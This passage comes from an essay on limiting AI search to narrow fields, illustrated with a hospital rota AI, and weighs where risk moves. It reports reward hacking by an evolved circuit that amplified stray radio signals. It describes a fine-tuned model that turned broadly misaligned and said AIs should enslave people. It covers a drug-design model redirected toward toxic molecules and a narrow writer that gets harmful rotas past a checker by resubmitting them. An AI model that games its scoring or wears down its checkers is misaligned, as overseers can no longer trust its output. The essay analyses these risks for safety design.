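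Later work suggests that filtering can be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest needed about 7,000 times as much computing power as unfiltered models to reach the same level in medicine.

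### Working out what the filter removed

A filter that reads one document at a time can miss a fact that is spread across many. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots*, with models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. In one experiment, they trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code number. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without seeing the distances again or reasoning step by step in writing. In another experiment, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

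The Paris experiment helps to explain where Drexler's approach would work. Distances to three known cities are generally enough to fix a point on a globe, so the remaining data determined the answer even though nobody had written it down. A missing dictionary is different, because nothing else in the data determines which sound means "water". The hospital could keep its AI from learning the next town's layout by never supplying a map, but it could not hide patients' reactions to an outbreak this way, because they show up in the arrival times.

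In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second copy came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned any animal. The effect disappeared when the two models had not started as the same model. Bengio's group has suggested that a broad AI could write the training data for a narrow one. If both started as the same model, the narrow AI might learn more than the data appeared to contain.

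### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training in one field can also change how a model behaves in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The examples discussed only code. The model then gave disturbing answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, including dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

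The team then changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on the same code with these requests didn't have the same effect. The first model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that sabotages its users, and applied it everywhere.

This undermines the assumption that what an AI learns in one field stays there, though it is not a failure of domaining in Yudkowsky's sense, because no search combined two fields. If the hospital trained its AI on old records in which staff had quietly adjusted the waiting times, the harm might show up in the leaflets for parents.

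### A circuit that picked up radio signals

All these leaks involve systems that learned from a great deal of text. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a 2002 paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, describes a much simpler search that had no knowledge of anything and also went outside the problem its designers had set.

Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but he supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches for connecting them. An evolutionary program tried arrangements on the real board, kept those that scored well, and recombined and varied them. Every option was a pattern of switch settings, so Layzell could have described the whole option space on paper.

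Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were stable enough to pass the two-millisecond test.

The search could do this because of how Layzell had scored it. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so in early trials nearly every circuit scored nothing and the program had no improvement to build on. He therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, which got the search started but also meant that a radio amplifier could score well. Bostrom says in *Superintelligence* that the circuit used the radio signal to produce the oscillation Layzell wanted. But Bird and Layzell report weak signals with a rapidly changing frequency, so this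 was reward hacking rather than an ingenious success.

Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Earlier ones had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, because they used it as part of the circuit. When the researchers simulated the working oscillators, including the small electrical side effects they expected in the real board, the simulated versions didn't oscillate.

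These circuits are therefore a modest precedent for Arbital's tic-tac-toe player that turns its transistors into a radio. They differ greatly from that player, since they only received signals and did no planning. But the search could produce them without a plan, as long as the real world affected the score.

Bird and Layzell explain that a simulation would have prevented this, because a simulated circuit can respond only to what the programmer has put into the simulation, and nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room. They regard this limit as a drawback because they wanted to study how new senses evolve, but it is the main advantage of simulation for a designer who wants no surprises.

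### Where the limits hold

Simulation is therefore one of the more dependable ways to narrow a search. If the hospital scored rotas in a program that contained only arrivals, staff and treatment times, the search could not exploit patients' fear of infection, because fear would not affect the score. It could still exploit errors in the program, as the search in the aircraft landing simulation did. The limit ends once the hospital scores rotas by what happens on the wards.

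A limit on an AI's knowledge can hold if developers leave the subject out from the start, the remaining data don't determine the missing facts, and the AI can't look them up. Technical details that somebody had to discover in a laboratory meet these conditions fairly well, but general facts about how people behave hardly meet them, because nearly everything an AI sees in a hospital is evidence about people.

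The evidence is weakest for domaining within a single general AI that knows about both fears and queues and is supposed to keep them separate. None of these experiments shows a dependable way to do that. The hospital could get closer to that separation by using one AI for leaflets and another for rotas, with separate training data and no shared memory, but it would then have to keep the two AIs apart. Drexler warned that safe specialists can add up to a risky system. A manager could create one just by pasting the leaflet AI's notes on frightened parents into the rota AI's instructions.

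## Whether the risk is reduced or moved

Risk relocation happens when reducing one risk raises another, in the same system or elsewhere. It can cancel the benefit of narrowing an AI's search even when the AI never leaves its field. For example, a hospital manager who pastes one AI's notes into another's instructions brings back a danger that narrowing had removed. The hospital is then worse off, even though its rota AI is no worse than before.

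### Target risks and countervailing risks

The terms "target risk" and "countervailing risk" come from *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book on health and environmental policy edited by the risk analyst John Graham and the law professor Jonathan Wiener. A target risk is the danger that a policy aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a danger that the policy creates or increases. Esty's 1996 review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, sets out their four types of countervailing risk. For a narrower search, the target risk is that an AI chooses a dangerous option nobody foresaw.

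| Type | What happens | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Part of the target risk comes back | The rota AI fails, so the hospital switches on version C, which may use any means |
| Risk substitution | A different risk appears | Patients wait longer because the rota AI cannot free any beds |
| Risk transfer | Other people face the same kind of risk | The hospital in the next town runs version C |
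| Risk transformation | Other people face a different kind of risk | A director uses the rota AI to punish staff who complain |

Countervailing risks vary greatly in size. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites American government figures on airbags from 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or one death for every 79 lives saved. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or one death for every five lives saved.

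Wiener warned against concluding from such examples that protective rules usually do more harm than good. He thought it almost certain that three decades of American risk regulation had helped on balance. Listing the places where narrowing the search might move the risk from AI is therefore not enough to argue against narrowing, because the list doesn't show how much risk would move to each place.

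Sometimes a better design reduces both risks. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) gives the later history of airbags as an example. Regulators required children to ride in the back, and manufacturers introduced airbags that adjust to the person in the seat.

### Smaller tanks and more trucks

Chemical engineers have debated a similar remedy since the 1970s. In 1974 an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". He asked why plants kept such large stocks of flammable and toxic materials. He said designers should try to remove a hazard before adding equipment and procedures to control it. Engineers now call this inherently safer design, and it closely resembles Arbital's advice not to run a dangerous search.

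Keeping less of a substance on site can also backfire. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia, gives the example of a plant that installs a smaller storage tank and may then have to take deliveries by truck instead of by rail. A rail car holds about ten times as much as a truck, so the switch means many more trips, all by road. A leak on the road can happen anywhere, away from the plant's detectors and the staff who know the chemical well, and the emergency crew may know little about what has spilled.

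Even so, a smaller tank limits the worst possible harm, which no alarm can do. If everything in it escaped in the worst possible weather, it would still do less harm around the plant than a full large tank could. An AI that can produce only rotas is limited in the same way. Its worst rota could leave a ward without nurses, which would be terrible, but it could not start a panic across the town.

Dennis Hendershot, writing in a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), says that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that any change made to reduce one hazard will affect others. By this standard, the claim that a narrow AI is safer is incomplete unless it specifies the hazard. Hendershot also points out that a material's dangerous property is sometimes the useful one, as with gasoline, which has to burn. Similarly, Version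 C's freedom to act outside the hospital allows both the rumour of infection and the evening clinics.

New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California require companies to review inherently safer designs for certain hazardous substances, according to Santo, Rose and colleagues (2023). Engineers doing such a review can conclude that the smaller tank is a bad idea. They can count the deliveries and measure the tank, but AI designers have few comparable numbers and must mostly reason about where the risk would go.

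### The boundary

Narrowing the search means that designers judge a few fields instead of a great many options. The hospital's designers no longer have to foresee the rumour, but they still have to decide whether staffing is a safe subject and whether it includes patients' complaints. If they wrongly include a field, they let in every harmful plan in it.

People may judge how dangerous a field is as badly as they judge how dangerous an option is. A designer who would never think of opening a jar with dynamite may also overlook the harm a rota can do when a sick person gives up and goes home. Fields also reflect how people divide up work and teaching, which need not match how dangers are distributed.

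Still, ten fields are much easier to think about than the 10<sup>15</sup> plans in the earlier example. If the designers judge each field correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they have about a 10% chance of misjudging at least one of the ten. Deciding in advance which fields the AI may combine is harder, because ten fields make 45 pairs. With the same accuracy, the chance of misjudging at least one pair is 36%. This favours Yudkowsky's suggestion that operators should approve each cross-field search when the need arises, since most pairs would never come up.

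Designers can also take their time drawing the boundary and show it to outsiders, who could read a list of ten approved subjects in a minute. The National Research Council says the best time for inherently safer choices is early, before a company has built its plant and customers have come to rely on the product. An AI's boundary is probably also easiest to change at the start, but that is when designers know least about how the AI behaves.

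Some risk moves to the boundary. The moved risk should be smaller than the risk removed if the approved fields are few and experts already know their dangers, as they do with staffing, but it could be larger if the list of fields grows over the years and nobody reviews the whole list again.

### Inside the field

Drug-design models only propose molecules, which is a very narrow task. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and their colleagues reported reversing part of such a model's objective so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. In under six hours the model generated tens of thousands of candidates, as the later review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them and withheld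 the operational details.

Fabio Urbina, who worked for the drug-discovery company involved, found the output unsettlingly familiar. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

Domaining would have allowed all of this, because the weapons are within the field. It would also have allowed the tricks English hospitals used to meet their targets.

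But the case is a poor example of an unforeseen option. People changed the objective on purpose, and the model had penalized toxicity in the first place because its developers foresaw that danger. A closer match would be a model that kept its usual objective and proposed a drug with a harm nobody had thought to score, such as one that cured patients but then poisoned rivers. The review also stresses that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect the model, not that the molecules were actually toxic. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn’t already have enough of them". That is a fair point about the danger of new molecules, but it doesn't remove the concern that redirecting the model took so little effort.

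The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban, has since set up a working group on AI, whose mandate began on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in March 2026. According to slides about the report (OPCW, 2026), the questions the group had to consider included the risks and indicators of misuse, as well as AI's opportunities for the organisation.

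Some developers have added their own safeguards. The *HybridMolGen* paper, which describes a later molecule-design model, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds. Its developers run every proposed molecule through toxicity filters and promise to build safety constraints into the models they release. Such filters should catch accidents, but they offer less protection against someone who controls the software and wants toxic compounds.

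Most of this danger has not moved. The toxic molecules were always in the option space, and a wider system able to design drugs would have them too. Narrowing increases the danger inside the field in only two ways. It may remove a safe option that the AI would otherwise have chosen, which is the gap in premise 4, or it may lead people to guard the system less carefully and share it more freely because "narrow" sounds harmless. Judging by the drug-design case, that mistake seems easy to make.

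### Harms a narrow system cannot see

Suppose the rota AI's model of the hospital leaves out tiredness. The AI finds that switching nurses back and forth between nights and days covers the Monday rush, and the average wait falls. The nurses become exhausted and start giving patients the wrong doses, but the AI can't tell this rota from a good one using its model.

Graham and Wiener found the same weakness in governments, where specialization "tends to blind the decision-maker" to risks outside their own area. As Esty recounts, Graham studied American fuel economy rules for cars. The rules led to smaller cars, which resulted in more injuries and deaths in crashes. Another chapter of the book considers adding less chlorine to drinking water to prevent cancer, and concludes that the extra disease from germs would probably outweigh the benefit.

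How much safety an AI loses by not understanding people depends on its objective. Version C may know everything about tiredness, but its objective is to reduce the average waiting time, so it has a reason to avoid exhausting nurses only if that slows the queue. Knowledge prevents harm only when something in the system counts that harm against a plan. With an objective as crude as the hospital's, ignorance of people reduces safety less than it first appears to, and it also prevents the AI from exploiting what it would have known. An AI with a better objective loses more safety when it doesn't understand people.

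Yudkowsky thought an AI could be careful without predicting everything people would consider harmful. In the discussion below Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI, he suggested it could try to avoid unnecessary effects and report any large effects it expects, so that people can check them. Such an AI might make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano saw little hope of defining this kind of caution without having the AI predict what its user would call a harm.

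The example of the tired nurses partly supports Christiano. An AI can report only the effects it represents, so this one would report that 12 nurses had changed shifts but not that they could hardly stay awake. Yudkowsky's proposal would work if the head nurse saw the 12 changes and realized how tired the nurses would be. That is likely for something as familiar as tiredness, but less likely for a harm that surprises everyone.

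The hospital could instead keep the rota writer narrow and have a separate system with wide knowledge check its work. Both Bengio's group and the list in Yudkowsky's novel allow this arrangement. Like the adjustable airbag, it could reduce both risks. Graham and Wiener faced a similar choice about who should weigh risks across all of government. They rejected giving the job to a single all-powerful agency, which they compared to a "physician king", and gave only cautious support to central oversight. Esty thought they should have gone further and backed a small body of experts with authority over many agencies.

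A wide checker is less worrying than a physician king if it can only object. But it offers less protection if the rota writer can keep trying. If the checker missed 1% of harmful rotas and its mistakes were independent, a writer that submitted 100 different harmful rotas would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

### Narrow systems joined together

Large organisations use many programs. Suppose the hospital has separate AIs to predict arrivals, write rotas, allocate beds, direct ambulances and draft public notices, each harmless on its own. A technician writes a short program that tries combinations of their suggestions and keeps the one with the lowest predicted wait. Each AI has stayed inside its field, but the hospital has rebuilt something close to version C, and one of the combinations may include a frightening public notice.

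In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues at length that people can combine such systems safely. He describes advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of services that each have their own task, such as translating a text or designing a machine. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could come to do everything people want from a general AI without containing a single agent that pursues broad goals of its own.

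Building AI from parts gives developers more places to intervene. They can decide what information each part receives, what it keeps and whether it may change, and they can test it before connecting it to anything. They can also have several independent systems produce competing proposals and have others look for faults. Drexler also argues that strong optimization for a limited task removes whatever doesn't serve that task, so a well-optimized component would have no spare time for unrelated planning, such as how to take over the world.

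That last argument applies to ambitions that don't serve the task, but not to shortcuts, which do serve the task as the objective defines it. English hospitals, for example, counted trolleys as beds to meet their target. An AI trained for a narrow task may also learn a lot about the wider world from its data.

The value of using several checkers depends on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose three checkers each miss a tenth of harmful plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, one harmful plan in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same plans, one in ten does. Drexler himself says that diversity among the systems is essential.

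He also concedes that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent nobody intended to build. He accepts that a comprehensive set of services would make a dangerous general AI easier to create, and he expects someone to create one unless others actively prevent it. He still thinks developers would find it easier to avoid troublesome arrangements of stable parts than to control one AI that rewrites itself.

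Drexler's collection includes a service that coordinates the others, and the risk depends largely on what that service does. If it only passes the arrivals forecast to the rota AI and the finished rota to the head nurse, nothing searches across fields. But if it ranks whole plans from every field by a single score, the system is again doing a wide search. The hospital would therefore have to narrow the coordinator as well as the specialists, and stop its staff from doing the coordinating by hand.

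### The people in charge

An AI that carries out limited orders leaves the choice of orders to people. Arbital calls moral hazard the obvious disadvantage of task-directed AGI, because users may be tempted to misuse it. According to Arbital, they face this temptation for as long as they use the AI, whereas the builders of an AI that pursues long-term good on its own authority face it mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over others.

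The hospital's director might ask for rotas that make the department look well staffed during an inspection, or that give a nurse who complained only night shifts. The AI would comply, because both requests are for rotas. Narrowing also gives new power to whoever approves the list of fields and grants permission to search across them, because that person decides where everyone else's AI may search. Even someone honest may start approving every request when there are hundreds a day.

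The drug-design experiment shows how easily an ordinary operator could put a model to dangerous use. Drug researchers reversed the objective of a model they already had. They did so as a warning, but someone else could do the same to cause harm.

A dishonest operator could do far more with a wide AI than with an equally obedient narrow one. A director could order version C to run a campaign of rumours against a rival hospital, but could use the rota AI only to abuse rotas. A narrow AI carries more risk from operators only when compared with an AI that acts on its own good judgement, a kind Yudkowsky thinks may be impossibly hard to build in practice.

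The hospital could also require one person to request a cross-field search and another to approve it, and keep records that an outside inspector could read. Such arrangements often fail, as the history of England's waiting-time targets shows, but people have much more experience restraining managers than restraining AIs.

### Rivals and successors

Suppose the rota AI shortens the average wait by ten minutes, while version C, in the next town, shortens it by an hour. Local newspapers would ask why patients were still waiting. The director might give in and switch on version C, or a successor who had never heard the reasons for the limit might. If the limit gives up too much of the possible improvement, it may only move the risk to another hospital or another year.

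In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) believes people can have most of what they want from AI without taking the largest risks. He worries about AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, the same properties that the *Singapore Consensus* uses to describe AI systems. He wants governments to stop companies from building AI that combines all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which avoids the full combination. He expects such tools to revolutionize medicine, accelerate science and improve education, and he thinks people could combine them into sophisticated systems while keeping oversight.

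His proposal only partly overlaps with narrowing. A very knowledgeable AI that proposed plans and waited for a person to approve them could count as a tool, because it would have little autonomy. But its search might still be as wide as version C's, and it would then carry the danger Bostrom saw in such tools.

#### The cost in ability

Christiano has long doubted that people would accept large losses of ability for safety, and he raised this objection to an AI that isn't allowed to model minds. In the discussion of task-directed AGI, he compared an AI that asks people for its instructions with one that predicts what they would say. He thought asking brought relatively little safety and put the system at "an incredible disadvantage". People would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. They would often need advice on those decisions from other AIs, and those AIs would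 have to refer their own decisions back to people. If each question led to ten more, three rounds would add 1,110 questions to the original one.

Yudkowsky disagreed that an AI taking short-term orders would be at a computational disadvantage compared with one that decided for itself what was good in the long run. He thought it could plausibly be much easier to build safely. An AI that is easier to build may also be ready sooner, which would give cautious developers some advantage over their rivals.

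Experiments suggest that some limits reduce an AI's performance much more than others. Closing off shortcuts barely reduced the performance of Thaman's models, whereas hiding the tests from coding agents made their honest work worse. Developers have good reason to adopt limits that barely affect performance. Competition matters much more for a limit like domaining, which might rule out the evening clinics.

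In 2019 Drexler thought that companies would have surprisingly little practical reason to build general agents, because separate services could do the same work. But by March 2025 Aguirre reported that major companies were concentrating vast resources on autonomous AI. In his account, companies want to automate human labour, and governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage.

Aguirre therefore relies on law more than on the appeal of tools. He proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from that liability. He considers this practical because only a few companies make the specialized chips, but he says the political will is missing.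 If governments did enforce such caps, a rival could not just run the wide system, and the objection from competition would be much weaker.

#### When only some developers narrow their systems

Without such laws, only some developers might narrow their systems. Suppose ten companies each run a wide system with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that narrowing lowers that chance to 2%. Suppose also that a milder safeguard would lower it only to 4%, but costs so little that every company would adopt it.

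| What the ten companies do | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| All run wide systems | 40% |
| Two narrow theirs | 36% |
| All adopt the mild safeguard | 34% |
| Four narrow theirs | 32% |
| Nine narrow theirs | 21% |
| All narrow theirs | 18% |

The mild safeguard does more good than having two companies narrow their searches, but less than having four do so. The objection that nobody will accept the loss of ability is therefore serious if almost every company would refuse, but narrowing can still be worthwhile if only some would. The figures in the table hold only if the companies that keep wide systems carry on as before. If those companies took customers from the others and ran their systems on more and riskier work, their 5% would rise.

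### Adding up the risks

The following figures are invented, but they show how several of these effects combine. Suppose the hospital's wide AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster through an option nobody foresaw. The narrow AI has a 1% chance of doing the same, plus a 1% chance of causing one through a harm it cannot see. It also fails to shorten the queue 30% of the time, and the hospital then switches on the wide AI. The total risk is

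1% + 1% + (30% × 5%) = 3.5%.

(Adding the chances slightly overstates the total, because more than one disaster could happen.) Narrowing has lowered the risk from 5% to 3.5%. Someone who looked only at the target risk in the narrow AI would have reported a fall from 5% to 1%.

The table below shows how far each figure would have to change, with the others held constant, before narrowing brought no gain.

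| Figure | Assumed | Gain vanishes at |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI's risk from unforeseen options | 1% | 2.5% |
| Narrow AI's risk from harms it cannot see | 1% | 2.5% |
| How often the narrow AI fails | 30% | 60% |
| Wide AI's risk when the hospital turns to it after a failure | 5% | 10% |
| Wide AI's risk whenever the hospital uses it | 5% | 2.9% |

The 10% is plausible, because a hospital that had planned to use the narrow AI might switch on the wide one in the middle of a bad winter, with untrained staff and no time for tests. The last row matters to people who think wide systems are already fairly safe. If the wide AI's risk were only 2%, the narrow AI's own risks would already equal it, and narrowing would make the hospital less safe.

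Smaller changes can also add up. If the risk from unseen harms were 2% and the narrow AI failed 40% of the time, the total would be 1% + 2% + 2%, which is 5% again. As long as the wide AI is equally risky in both uses, narrowing helps only when

narrow AI's own risks < wide AI's risk × share of the time the narrow AI succeeds.

Here that means 2% < 5% × 70%, or 2% < 3.5%.

The switch to the wide AI after a failure accounts for 1.5 of the 3.5 percentage points. If the hospital refused to switch, the total would fall to 2%, but its patients would keep waiting, and long waits have been linked to higher death rates. Refusing is safer only if the chance of a comparable disaster without any AI is below 5%.

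The calculation leaves out risks involving dishonest operators, joined systems and the hospital in the next town. If narrowing the search increased those risks by a combined 1.5 percentage points, the gain would disappear.

The failure rate is the easiest of these figures to measure, because the hospital could run the narrow AI for a winter and see whether the queue got shorter. Harms that the AI cannot detect are harder to count, but medicine has methods for finding harm that nobody reported. Wiener describes a Harvard study in which trained reviewers went through more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State. They found that medical care had injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays, and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Reviewers could examine this hospital's records in the same way, comparing those from before and after it adopted its rota AI.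 They might notice the wrong doses even if nobody had thought to ask about tired nurses.

A hospital can learn this way only if it survives its mistakes. Wiener points out that nobody can learn from a disaster that ends civilization, so the case for taking precautions in advance is strongest for such risks. He adds that people must still assess what those precautions could cause, because a measure against one catastrophe may make another more likely.
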